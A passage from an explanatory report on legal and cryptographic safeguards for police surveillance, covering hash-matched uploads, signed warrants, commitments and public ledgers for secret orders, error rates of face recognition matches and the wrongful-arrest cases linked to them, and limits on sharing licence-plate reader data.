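on refusal:                      stop; delete data, results and outputs
```

The program has to accept the officer's claim of urgency without verifying it. Article 5 sets a 24-hour limit for requesting authorisation but no deadline for the answer, so unless national law adds one, a slow authority could leave an unauthorised deployment running for days. Deletion does not undo a stop or an arrest already made.

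### Files that a platform has flagged

Online platforms scan uploads for known images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a hash of each file, a short string that serves as its fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified. When a file matches, American law requires the company to report it to a national clearinghouse, which passes the report to the police. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an officer may then open the file without a warrant.

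Since the Fourth Amendment binds only the state, the platform's own scan needs no warrant. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat what a private party has already done, but they need a warrant to go further. The disagreement is over whether police go further than the platform's scan when they open a matched file.

In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that police do not need a warrant to open a file Google has flagged by its hash. Someone at Google had previously looked at an image with the same hash, so it was virtually certain what the detective would see. The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Nobody at Google had opened the four files attached to Wilson's email. The agent who opened them learned what they showed and used that to apply for warrants. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with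 the Ninth that police need a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

*Miller* depends on the match being reliable. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash, so a match means the files are identical for all practical purposes. A perceptual hash is designed to survive resizing and compression and will occasionally match two different pictures, which makes "virtually certain" harder to defend. Following *Wilson* is also fairly easy. A hash match is strong evidence, much stronger than a face match, whose value as probable cause is disputed, so a judge will rarely refuse the warrant.

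In *Chatrie*, the Court listed emails and photographs among the things that users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. That weakens any argument that users have no privacy in their attachments, but it does not settle how far the private search doctrine extends.

Police software could easily follow the stricter rule. The clearinghouse's reports have a field for whether the company's staff viewed the file. If the answer is no, the case-management system could keep the file locked until an officer supplies a warrant.

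### Policies, warrant numbers and signatures

The weakest way to enforce a warrant requirement is to have a policy that staff must get a warrant but leave the data readable to anyone with a login. This works for staff who intend to comply. Deterring the others depends on someone noticing the violation later and on a sanction serious enough to matter, but the good-faith exception often removes the sanction.

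Software that requires a warrant number gets only weak evidence that a warrant exists. For *WarrInt* (2026), Ukani, Greer and colleagues interviewed judges, clerks, agents and companies' legal staff about how American warrants reach technology companies. At the largest companies, an officer registers on a web portal and uploads the warrant as a PDF, which staff typically review in under ten minutes. The country has no central list of its 1.2 million or more sworn officers, so portals rely on clues such as an fbi.gov email address. Companies expect to see a case number, but courts seal most of these cases, and clerks may not confirm that a sealed case exists.

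Forgers have exploited this. In September 2023 Verizon accepted a fraudulent search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Online sellers have offered to impersonate police officers for $100 to $250.

WarrInt, a prototype, adds a digital signature. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer approved exactly this text. An ordinary signature over the whole file would not survive the way American courts work, because clerks add case numbers and stamps after the judge has signed, and people print, fax and rescan the pages. WarrInt therefore signs the words and their positions:

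1. After the judge signs, software in the clerk's office reads the pages and records every word and where it stands.
2. The software signs this record with the judge's or court's private key and prints it as a barcode on an extra page.
3. The company's software checks the signature, reads the warrant it received and highlights every difference from the signed record.
4. A legal analyst decides which differences matter. A smudged stamp does not, but a changed email address does.

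In tests on real federal documents and altered copies, the system identified every attempted forgery. To deploy it, the federal courts would have to issue keys to judges, which they do not yet do. Ukani and colleagues do not address agents who lie to a judge, or judges and clerks who abuse their authority.

The difference between the two checks is easy to see in code:

```
NUMBER:     release if warrant_number is not empty

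SIGNATURE:  release if the court's signature is valid
                   and the record is within the warrant's scope
                   and the warrant has not expired
```

Even the second version controls only access through this program. The records are stored in readable form on the company's server, so an administrator can copy them without running the program. Preventing this kind of access requires keeping the records unreadable until the court takes part.

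### Records that need the court's key

In 2014, while the White House was planning to leave phone records with the phone companies and make the National Security Agency get a warrant for them, Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh published protocols for such an arrangement. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, Felten's summary, describes three parties: a data source, an investigator and a court. The published protocols are more elaborate, but a stripped-down version shows the idea:

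1. The phone company encrypts each customer's record with a separate key. It gives the investigator the whole encrypted archive and gives the court the keys.
2. The investigator asks the court for an order covering record 3.
3. If the court agrees, it publishes a sealed version of the order.
4. The court then sends the investigator the key to record 3, and the other records stay unreadable.
5. If someone challenges the order later, the court unseals it, and everyone can see which record it covered.

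The sealed version is a cryptographic commitment. It reveals nothing about its content, yet its author cannot change the content afterwards. A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, takes the number to be sealed, *m*, and a random number, *r*, and publishes

c = g^m × h^r mod p

where g, h and p are fixed public numbers and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take g = 4, h = 9 and p = 23. To commit to record 3, the court picks a random number, say 5, and publishes 4³ × 9⁵ mod 23, which is 6. To unseal the order, it reveals the 3 and the 5, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Until then the 6 gives nothing away, because record 4 would also produce 6 if the random number were 9. With such small numbers, a dishonest court could find that alternative and claim it had meant record 4 all along. Real systems use numbers so large that finding a second answer should be out of reach.

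In Kroll, Felten and Boneh's design, the phone company does not have to learn which record the investigator read. That prevents leaks by its employees, but it also removes a check, because the company cannot contest an order it cannot see. In the simplified version, anyone who steals the court's keys can read the whole archive. The researchers tested one of their more advanced protocols and found it reasonably fast even for national-scale data.

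A geofence search doesn't fit this pattern, because the police have no record number to put in the order. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes a protocol that offers a partial solution for crimes in a series. If the same gang robs three banks, the phone companies can supply encrypted lists of the phones near each one, and the protocol reveals only the phones that appear on all the lists, so bystanders at a single bank stay hidden. The protocol would not have helped in Midlothian, where there was only one robbery and so no other list to compare.

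### Secret orders on a public ledger

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that lets the public check that secret surveillance orders followed the rules, rather than one that locks the data. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal the orders behind such requests and forbid the company to tell the user, who cannot appeal against an order without knowing it exists. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that courts then forget to lift the seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

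The proposed system uses an append-only ledger, a public list that participants can add to but nobody can edit. For each order:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which its secrecy ends.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company hands over the data, then posts a commitment to what it sent and a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
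4. When the secrecy ends, the public can demand that the judge open the commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true, such as "the account in this sealed request is the same as the account in that sealed order", and reveals nothing else. Pedersen commitments, for example, allow such a proof. If two commitments contain the same account number, dividing one by the other cancels the g part and leaves only a power of h. A standard protocol then lets the agency prove that it knows the exponent without disclosing it, provided the judge has shared the random number used in the order's commitment. Frankle and colleagues use a more general technique that can handle more complicated statements.

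Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With the ledger in place, the forged orders would have had no judge's commitment behind them, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, and an honest company would have noticed. But a company colluding with the agency could post nothing, and they concede that no technology can prevent this. They suggest that trial judges check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. That would not catch surveillance that never leads to a trial, as in Brooklyn.

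The system also produces national statistics without pooling any court's secrets. It does this through secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to one another. Each judge splits a figure into random-looking shares and sends one share to each of twelve appeals courts. With two judges, three servers and arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, it works like this:

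| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, 7 orders | 52 | 81 | 74 | 07 |
| Judge B, 4 orders | 13 | 60 | 31 | 04 |
| Total on each server | 65 | 41 | 05 | 11 |

The servers publish only their totals, which add up to the correct answer of 11 orders. No server receives enough information to work out how many orders either judge issued.

Frankle and colleagues showed that their methods could scale to the federal system's roughly 900 judges, but no court appears to have adopted them.

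These proofs can show that a request matches an order, but not that the agent's sworn statement was true or that the judge read it carefully. A magistrate signed the warrant in *Chatrie* and the officers followed its steps, so it would have passed every cryptographic check described so far, but a federal judge still found it plainly unconstitutional. Refusal rates might give a rough idea of how carefully judges review requests, but the basic ledger records only approved requests. Courts could add refusals without much difficulty.

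### Building access into encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys, so a company that receives a warrant cannot hand over readable messages. Many proposals to give police access rely on key escrow, in which a trusted body stores keys that can open people's messages.

Security researchers have objected to this for decades. The key store has to be open enough for police to use regularly and secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. If someone copies the keys, nobody may ever find out, because decrypting a message leaves no trace. Insiders can also abuse their access. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, accept these objections and note that foreign states and insiders have already abused wiretapping systems. They ask whether cryptography could at least make abuse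 visible.

Their design has users, police and a judge, and three rules that somebody must fix before it starts. One sets out which warrants the system will ever accept, for example by capping the number of targets. Another defines what the public learns about each warrant, and the last defines which messages a warrant covers. For messages sent after a warrant takes effect, the design works as follows:

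1. The police obtain a warrant from the judge.
2. They activate it by posting three things on a public ledger: a proof that the system's rules allow it, the information the public is entitled to, and the warrant itself in encrypted form.
3. The sender's app fetches the latest post and encrypts each message twice. The recipient opens one copy in the normal way.
4. The police process the other copy together with their warrant. If the warrant covers the message, they get the text. If it doesn't, they learn nothing about the text.

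The last step uses non-interactive secure computation, which lets one of two parties compute an agreed function of both their secrets from a single message. Here the secrets are the warrant and the text. The function returns the text only when the warrant covers it, and the sender's app never receives information about whom the police are watching.

Messages sent before the warrant are much harder to handle, because the app has to encrypt them before anyone knows whether an investigation will follow. Green and colleagues need a tool called extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with proof of a stated fact can open it. Here, the proof would have to show that a judge had approved a warrant covering the message and that the police had published the required information about it. Cryptographers think a fully general version of this tool is unlikely to exist,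 and Green and colleagues proved that any system with their guarantees for past messages would yield a form of the tool. They suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

That is a serious limitation, because police usually start investigating after the crime. The search in *Chatrie* was entirely retrospective. The cryptography works best for something like a wiretap, where the police choose the target before they start listening.

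Other designs also restrain the police. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) spreads the power to unlock a device across other people's devices, which makes mass unlocking difficult. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* lets the authority prove it was unable to open a particular user's messages. Under *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network, an agency that abuses its access could lose it, and users would be able to see that happen.

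Green and colleagues reply to the security objection by saying that their ledger contains no decryption secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking into it. If someone steals and uses the police's keys, this leaves a public trace, and the operators can issue new keys. This is a good answer to the risk of undetected theft. But the trace appears only when the thief can already read messages, and a government that controls the rules could raise the cap on targets until the system allowed mass surveillance. Determined criminals could also encrypt their messages with a separate program before sending them. Green and colleagues concede this last point and say that they are investigating what is feasible, not proposing a system for real use.

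### Checking a list that nobody may see

In 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare users' iCloud photos with a list of known child abuse images, using private hash matching and without opening messages. Tech Policy Press' *New technology may bridge privacy debate on encrypted messaging* explains that Apple would learn nothing about a user's photos until the number of matches passed a threshold, and would then see only the matching ones. Users would not see the list, because seeing it could help people evade detection.

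No judge authorises such a scan, and it covers people nobody suspects. Their protection therefore depends heavily on what is on the list. Apple abandoned the plan after critics objected that the company, perhaps under government pressure, could add lawful images to the list or use a special list for one person.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three ways for the public to check such a system. Outside groups, such as child-safety organisations, can certify that they approved the list. The operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list without revealing the list's contents. Users eventually receive a notice if the system wrongly matched one of their files. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software.

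*PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that an operator uses a special list for one person. The operator publishes a 32-byte commitment to its list and must then prove in every comparison that it is using that same list. In tests on sets of up to about 17 million items, this took 1.2 to 2 times as long as the same kind of comparison without the commitment. The protocol finds only exact matches, so a photo service would still need a perceptual hash that gives altered copies of an image the same value.

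A committed list can still include images that should not be on it. If a government forces the company to add a protest poster before publishing the commitment, the system will search everyone's photos for the poster, and every proof of consistency will still be valid. Scheffler and colleagues' second check could expose this, but only if someone thinks to ask about that poster.

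## What a computer match proves about a suspect

A judge in the United States needs probable cause to sign an arrest warrant. When the main evidence is a face recognition match, its weight depends on how many innocent people would also have matched. The software doesn't report that number, and people easily mistake the score it does report for a probability of guilt.

### Scores and ranked lists

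Face recognition software turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, designed so that two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. It compares the lists and expresses their closeness as a similarity score. Police use the score in two ways:

- In live facial recognition, the software raises an alert if a passer-by's score against anyone on the watchlist reaches the similarity threshold.
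- In a database search, an investigator uploads a picture of an unknown suspect (the probe image), and the software lists the most similar photos in a collection such as driving licences or arrest records, with the highest score at the top.

A face recognition score measures resemblance on a scale that the manufacturer chose. Police in Florida arrested the wrong man, 52-year-old Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, after a search returned a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. London's cameras raise an alert at a score of 0.64, and nearly all the people they flag are correctly identified. Neither number is the chance that the match is correct. Calculating that chance requires knowing how often strangers score as high and how likely the right person was to be among the faces compared.

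A ranked list always has someone at the top. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, the innocent person who looks most like the probe image ranks first. In the Ohio murder case against Tolbert, the search returned several photos of several people, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*.

Even a correct match only identifies the person in the picture. Other evidence has to show that this person committed the crime.

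### How many alerts are correct

For live facial recognition, three quantities determine how far an officer can trust an alert. Let *m* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *h* the hit rate (the share of those people whom the system flags), and *f* the false alert rate (the share of everyone else whom it flags). Then

share of alerts that are correct = m×h / (m×h + (1−m)×f)

The top of the fraction counts correct alerts and the bottom counts all alerts. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, the police are looking for 10 of them, and the hit rate is 0.9:

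| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | 9 | about 16.7 | about 35% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 9 | about 1.7 | about 84% |

In the first row, the system flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent people, but most of its alerts are wrong because 99,990 of the people walking past were innocent.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software on footage from real deployments and finished its report in March 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, the false alert rate was 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people and 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, according to High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

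The software compares every face with every entry, so a list ten times as long produces ten times as many false alerts. Both results equal one false match in about 60 million comparisons. The average London watchlist had 15,537 entries between September 2024 and May 2025. At the tested threshold, a list that long would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 3,900.

### London's results on the street

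The police have done much better than that in practice. The judges took these figures from a summary of the evidence by one of the police's own barristers:

| Period | Similarity threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.6 until June, 0.62 for part of July, 0.64 from 25 July | One per 33,435 faces; 2.1% of all alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None among 453 alerts |
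| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12, of which four led to no contact with the police |

In the first period about 98% of alerts were correct, compared with 35% in the worked example. False alerts were rarer than in the laboratory's test, for reasons the judges do not explain, but the larger cause was that many more wanted people passed the cameras. There were about 47 correct alerts for each false one, so roughly one face in 700 set off a correct alert, compared with one in 11,000 in the worked example. Even at the test's false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, about 89% of alerts would have been correct with London's share of wanted people.

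London's record would therefore not necessarily hold elsewhere. If a force used the same system where only one passer-by in 100,000 was on the watchlist, about 23% of its alerts would be correct, assuming the false alert rate from the first row and a hit rate of 0.9.

The run of 453 alerts without an error is good evidence, though a system that was wrong in 0.7% of its alerts would produce such a run about one time in 24. Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. Testers can measure the hit rate by sending volunteers past the camera, but on a real street nobody knows which wanted people walked by unnoticed, so the hit rate of 0.9 in these calculations is an assumption.

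A police witness told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by gender or race. The claimants did not dispute this, and nobody referred the judges to the text of the laboratory's report. When a system rarely makes errors, a test produces few to compare, so it could miss a moderate difference between groups.

### Mistaken for a brother

The false alert rate is an average, and some people face a much higher risk than others. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

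The officers doubted that Thompson was the right man but still questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. A copy of his passport photo on his phone helped settle the matter. He later brought the case that Holgate and Farbey decided against him.

Most Londoners have a tiny chance of triggering a false alert on a given day, but the chance could be quite high for a man whose brother is on the watchlist, and he faces it every time he walks past a camera. An officer can't catch this kind of error just by comparing the two photos, because the brothers really do look alike.

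### Searching a database for an unknown suspect

This problem is worse in a database search, because the software picks the closest lookalikes out of millions of people. Suppose investigators search eight million licence photos, and one stranger in a million would reach a given score. About eight innocent people will reach it. Suppose also that the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database and, if there, a 90% chance of reaching the score. On average the search then finds 0.45 culprits and eight innocent people, so someone picked at random from the high scorers has about a 5% chance of being the culprit.

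Further evidence can raise that chance. How much it helps depends on how much more often the evidence turns up for culprits than for innocent people with similar scores. With invented but plausible figures:

| What the police add to the match | How much likelier if the person is the culprit | Chance that the person is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 5% |
| A witness picks the person out of several photos. Witnesses would pick the culprit 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time. | 6 times | 25% |
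| The same, except that witnesses would pick this innocent person 50% of the time because of the resemblance. | 1.2 times | 6% |
| The culprit must live in a particular town, where one in 1,000 people in the database lives, and so does this person. | 1,000 times | 98% |

The third row is the realistic one for a photo line-up that follows a face search. The software has already chosen someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness who sees the likeness adds very little evidence. Facts unrelated to appearance, such as where the suspect lives or where their phone was, are much stronger evidence, and they can also clear someone if the police look for them.

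### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on an arrest of this kind. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail on suspicion of check fraud after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, identified him with face recognition. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the check. He sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, accusing Kilmer of relying on the match alone.

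ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

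The case is at an early stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling. Even so, the decision goes further than a police policy can, because it treats corroboration as a constitutional requirement, and an officer who ignores it may have to pay damages.

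### Rules that a match is only a lead

Florence already had a policy that, according to Osorio's complaint, allowed officers to use face recognition for leads but not to establish identity. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a model policy under which a face search "does not by itself establish probable cause to arrest or obtain a search warrant".

A case in Reno, Nevada, shows that an officer's knowledge of the rule may achieve little. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the amended complaint of a man named Killinger. His lawyers write that the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on facial recognition needed corroboration, that there had been none, and that the arrest should never have happened.

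In Dillon's case the police did have something besides the match, but it was the weak kind of evidence. They applied for a warrant using the match and a photo line-up. The crime was an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes Dillon as a commercial crabber who had never been to the city. His lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) list in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) what they say the officer knew and left out of the application:

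- the probe image was of low quality;
- a search of plate reader records indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county on the days around the incident;
- the suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, and Dillon lived in Fort Myers, far away;
- Dillon had firmly denied it;
- he had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked.

These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the officer had already run the check that should have cleared Dillon, and the judge never heard the result. American courts can find a warrant invalid when an officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge about something that mattered to probable cause. Dillon's lawyers argue that this happened here, and lawyers in other cases might argue the same. Maryland police hid their reliance on a false match when they applied for a warrant against Kimberlee Williams, who then spent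 six months in jail, according to the ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. In Tolbert's case, Cleveland police did not tell the judge that their application to search his home relied on face recognition. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed.

A "lead only" policy seems to fail either when an officer skips the corroboration or when an officer finds evidence but tells the judge only about the part that fits. Software could make such selective reporting harder. The search system could produce a report with the probe image and the full list of candidates and their scores, and the court's filing system could reject any application that mentions a face search without that report attached. But an officer who conceals the search would get past this check unless the court could also see the search system's audit log.

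Detroit has tried to define corroboration more strictly. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes how its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face search pointed to him and a security contractor, who had only watched the shop's video, then picked him out of a photo line-up. The city settled for $300,000 in 2024, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search or a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which it had used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants.

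This deals with the problem in the table's third row, and an auditor can check it by looking in the case file for evidence that predates the line-up and doesn't depend on the suspect's looks. Jones proposes an earlier control, a warrant for the face search itself. That would reduce the number of searches, but a judge who approves a search cannot know whether its top result will be the right person.

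Nobody knows how common these wrongful arrests are. The ACLU counted Kimberlee Williams's arrest as the fourteenth known case in the country, and others have come to light since. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports another from Jacksonville, in which a 38-year-old man lost $45,000 and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. Any count misses people who never learned that software had picked them out. There is also no national figure for how many face searches police run, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

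### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, has raised the same problem on the street by giving its officers an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photo collections and returns a name and immigration details. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app's use in June 2025 and later put the collections at about 200 million images.

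In October 2025 the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By this account, an officer may disregard evidence of American citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner. That reverses the "lead only" rule, since the match outweighs the evidence that would normally be used to check it.

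404 Media also reported on a detained woman whom officers scanned twice. The app returned two different names, so at least one was wrong.

The size of the collection is a reason for caution. At the London test's rate of one false match in about 60 million comparisons, a search of 200 million photos would return about three strangers for every face. ICE's app may use much stricter settings, so this is only an illustration. A person whose own photo is in the collection will usually score higher than any stranger, but if their photo isn't there, the top match may be a stranger. Even when the app identifies the right person, their immigration record may be outdated, for example if they have since become a citizen.

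### Can a number amount to suspicion?

Better software will make some of these errors rarer. Legal scholars disagree about whether an accurate enough system could justify a search or an arrest on its own.

A program might predict which cars contain drugs and be right about nine in ten of the cars it flags. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* reports that when people made predictions of this kind, courts consistently rejected statistical likelihood as not specific enough to the individual, even under the most permissive legal standards. According to the article, the issue will become more urgent because AI predictions will be more accurate and more tempting for police to use.

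There is a good argument for relying on the program's match. All evidence is uncertain, and an officer's hunch or a witness's memory may well be right less than nine times in ten. American law also already accepts one detector that cannot explain its results, the drug-sniffing dog. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can establish probable cause if training and testing show that the dog is reliable, although the defendant may challenge the evidence of reliability.

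In *Plausible Cause*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who later co-wrote the proposal to cap the number of searches, argues that accuracy is not enough because probable cause has never been about numbers. He says the police must explain why the facts they observed suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can examine their explanation. An explanation also shows what evidence would undermine it. If police suspect a driver because she makes short trips to many houses at night, she can answer that she delivers prescriptions. If a program gives only "90%", neither she nor the judge can tell which innocent facts would matter.

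Michael Rich reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016). The law requires officers to consider all the circumstances, but an algorithm uses only the data it receives, so Rich would let a prediction count as one factor but never as sufficient by itself. This objection weakens as systems take in more information, while Brennan-Marquez's still applies, because a program could use every available fact without providing a reason that a judge can assess.

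A face match is an awkward case for both sides because it comes with a reason. The judge can compare the two photographs and see the likeness. But the photographs can't show how many other people look just as similar, which depends on the size of the database and whether the culprit is in it. So here too, the judge needs the numbers as well as an explanation. A judge who asked for them would treat a 5% candidate from a licence database very differently from an alert in London, where about 98% of alerts were correct. Judge Meredith's wording in *Osorio* makes no such distinction and would apparently rule out an arrest based on either alone.

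How the police intend to use a match may matter as much as its accuracy. Abelson (2025), in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, argues that the Supreme Court implicitly requires more evidence of probable cause the further the police intrude on someone's privacy or liberty. On that view, a match too weak to justify an arrest might still justify a less intrusive step. For example, the police can look up where a suspect lives or check plate reader records they already hold without contacting the suspect. In Dillon's case, either check would have given the police strong reason to doubt the match before his arrest.

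## Limits of place, agency and purpose

A plate reader is a camera that records passing vehicles' number plates in a searchable database. According to Robert Dillon's lawyers, a search of such records pointed to his innocence before his arrest. An officer who wants to know where his former wife parks at night can run the same kind of search from the same account. The law allows the first search and forbids the second because their purposes differ. Other jurisdictional limits depend on which agency is acting, or where.

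### Rules about requests

To enforce a limit like this, software compares facts about each request with a rule. Computer scientists call this attribute-based access control. The attributes include who is asking, for which agency, from where, for what purpose and about whose data. California forbids its police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. A city there that also wanted to allow only criminal investigations could use a rule like this:

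```
allow search if  the user's account is active
            and  the user's agency is a state or local agency in California
            and  the purpose is a criminal investigation
otherwise refuse
```

The rule refuses by default, which suits a public authority, but it is only as good as its attributes:

| Attribute | Where it comes from | Can the system check it? |
|---|---|---|
| User | The login | Yes, unless someone shares or steals it |
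| User's agency | The company's customer records | Yes, if the company labelled the agency correctly |
| Camera's location | The installation record | Yes |
| Date of the search | The server's clock | Yes |
| Case number | The officer | Only with a link to the agency's case files |
| Purpose | The officer | No |
| Whom the search is for | The officer, if the form asks | No |

The rule limits officers' access, but those same officers supply the case number, the purpose and the name of anyone else the search is for. An officer who means to break the rule will enter a false purpose. Requiring these entries still helps against honest mistakes, because an officer who doesn't know the law will probably enter the true purpose, and the software can then refuse the search.

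### How police share plate data

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, runs the best-known plate-reader network in the United States. It has installed more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Each police force that buys cameras has its own network and chooses who else may search it. The force can share access with individual agencies, agencies in its state or within a given distance, agencies nationwide, or nobody.

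A police department can turn on Flock's nationwide option without noticing. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) reports that, according to Flock's documentation, ticking a single box activates it. A security specialist quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, mentions a police chief who said he had not known that his department had opted in.

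State laws limit the sharing of license plate data in different ways. Since 2016, California has barred its police from sharing plate data with out-of-state or federal agencies for any reason, according to the digital rights group EFF. Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) explains that Illinois passed a law in 2023 barring sharing for investigations of out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. An out-of-state agency must first declare in writing that it will not use the data for those purposes. California's limit depends mainly on which agency is asking, which software can check, while the Illinois limit depends on the purpose of the request.

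In 2025 the state of Washington had no law on plate readers, but its Keep Washington Working Act limited how local police could help with civil immigration enforcement. An anonymous campaign page, *Documented Misuse*, says that Washington banned the use of plate readers for immigration enforcement in March 2026 and that Connecticut did the same in May.

### Direct sharing and unapproved access

The University of Washington researchers asked 48 law enforcement agencies in the state for their Flock records and received them from more than 30. They distinguish three ways immigration agencies benefited from local cameras. A local agency could share its network with them directly, a federal agency could search a network without its owner's approval, or a local officer could search on a federal agency's behalf.

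At least eight local agencies shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Someone at each agency had allowed the sharing, and no software failed. Whether the sharing was lawful depended on what the Border Patrol did with the data. Direct sharing is not limited to Flock. Citizen Newspaper Group reported that the village of Forest Park, Illinois, gave federal border officers access to its license plate data through a Motorola system.

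The Border Patrol also searched the networks of at least ten Washington police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. It ran thousands of these searches from May to August 2025, giving the reason for some as "immigration" and for others as only "investigation" or "targeting". The researchers could not establish whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access or whether the departments had opted in to nationwide searches.

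When Illinois officials audited a sample of 12 local agencies in August 2025, they also found that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had gained access to Illinois plate data through a pilot programme. The Illinois Secretary of State's office said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and that its leadership had not known about the pilot, according to Wednesday Journal (2025). In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had run limited pilots with two federal agencies.

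Flock paused the pilots, put federal users in a separate category, and excluded them from statewide and nationwide searches. This was a sensible fix because the company knows which of its customers are federal agencies without asking them.

### Searching on someone else's behalf

A rule limiting which agencies may search does not stop an authorised officer from running a search as a favour to another agency. In May 2025 someone at the sheriff's office in Yakima County, Washington, ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE". The searches appear in the logs of at least ten other agencies in the state. Police in Kent ran searches marked "HSI assist". HSI is Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that investigates crimes such as trafficking but has recently moved most of its staff to deportation work. Police outside Washington searched the state's cameras thousands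 of times, giving reasons such as "immigration".

These numbers include only officers who said what they were doing. A favour recorded as "investigation" looks like ordinary police work, so the true total could be much higher.

In San Francisco the favours passed through two intermediaries. A police audit published in June 2026 found 299 searches over about a year that broke California's sharing law. Mission Local (2026) reports how they happened:

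1. San Francisco's police shared their plate data with the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a clearinghouse for police information. State law allows this.
2. The centre let a federally funded group in Sacramento, the Western States Information Network, use its access at night.
3. The group's analysts ran searches for outside agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service, the U.S. Marshals and the Oregon state police. They reportedly did not know that California law prohibited this.

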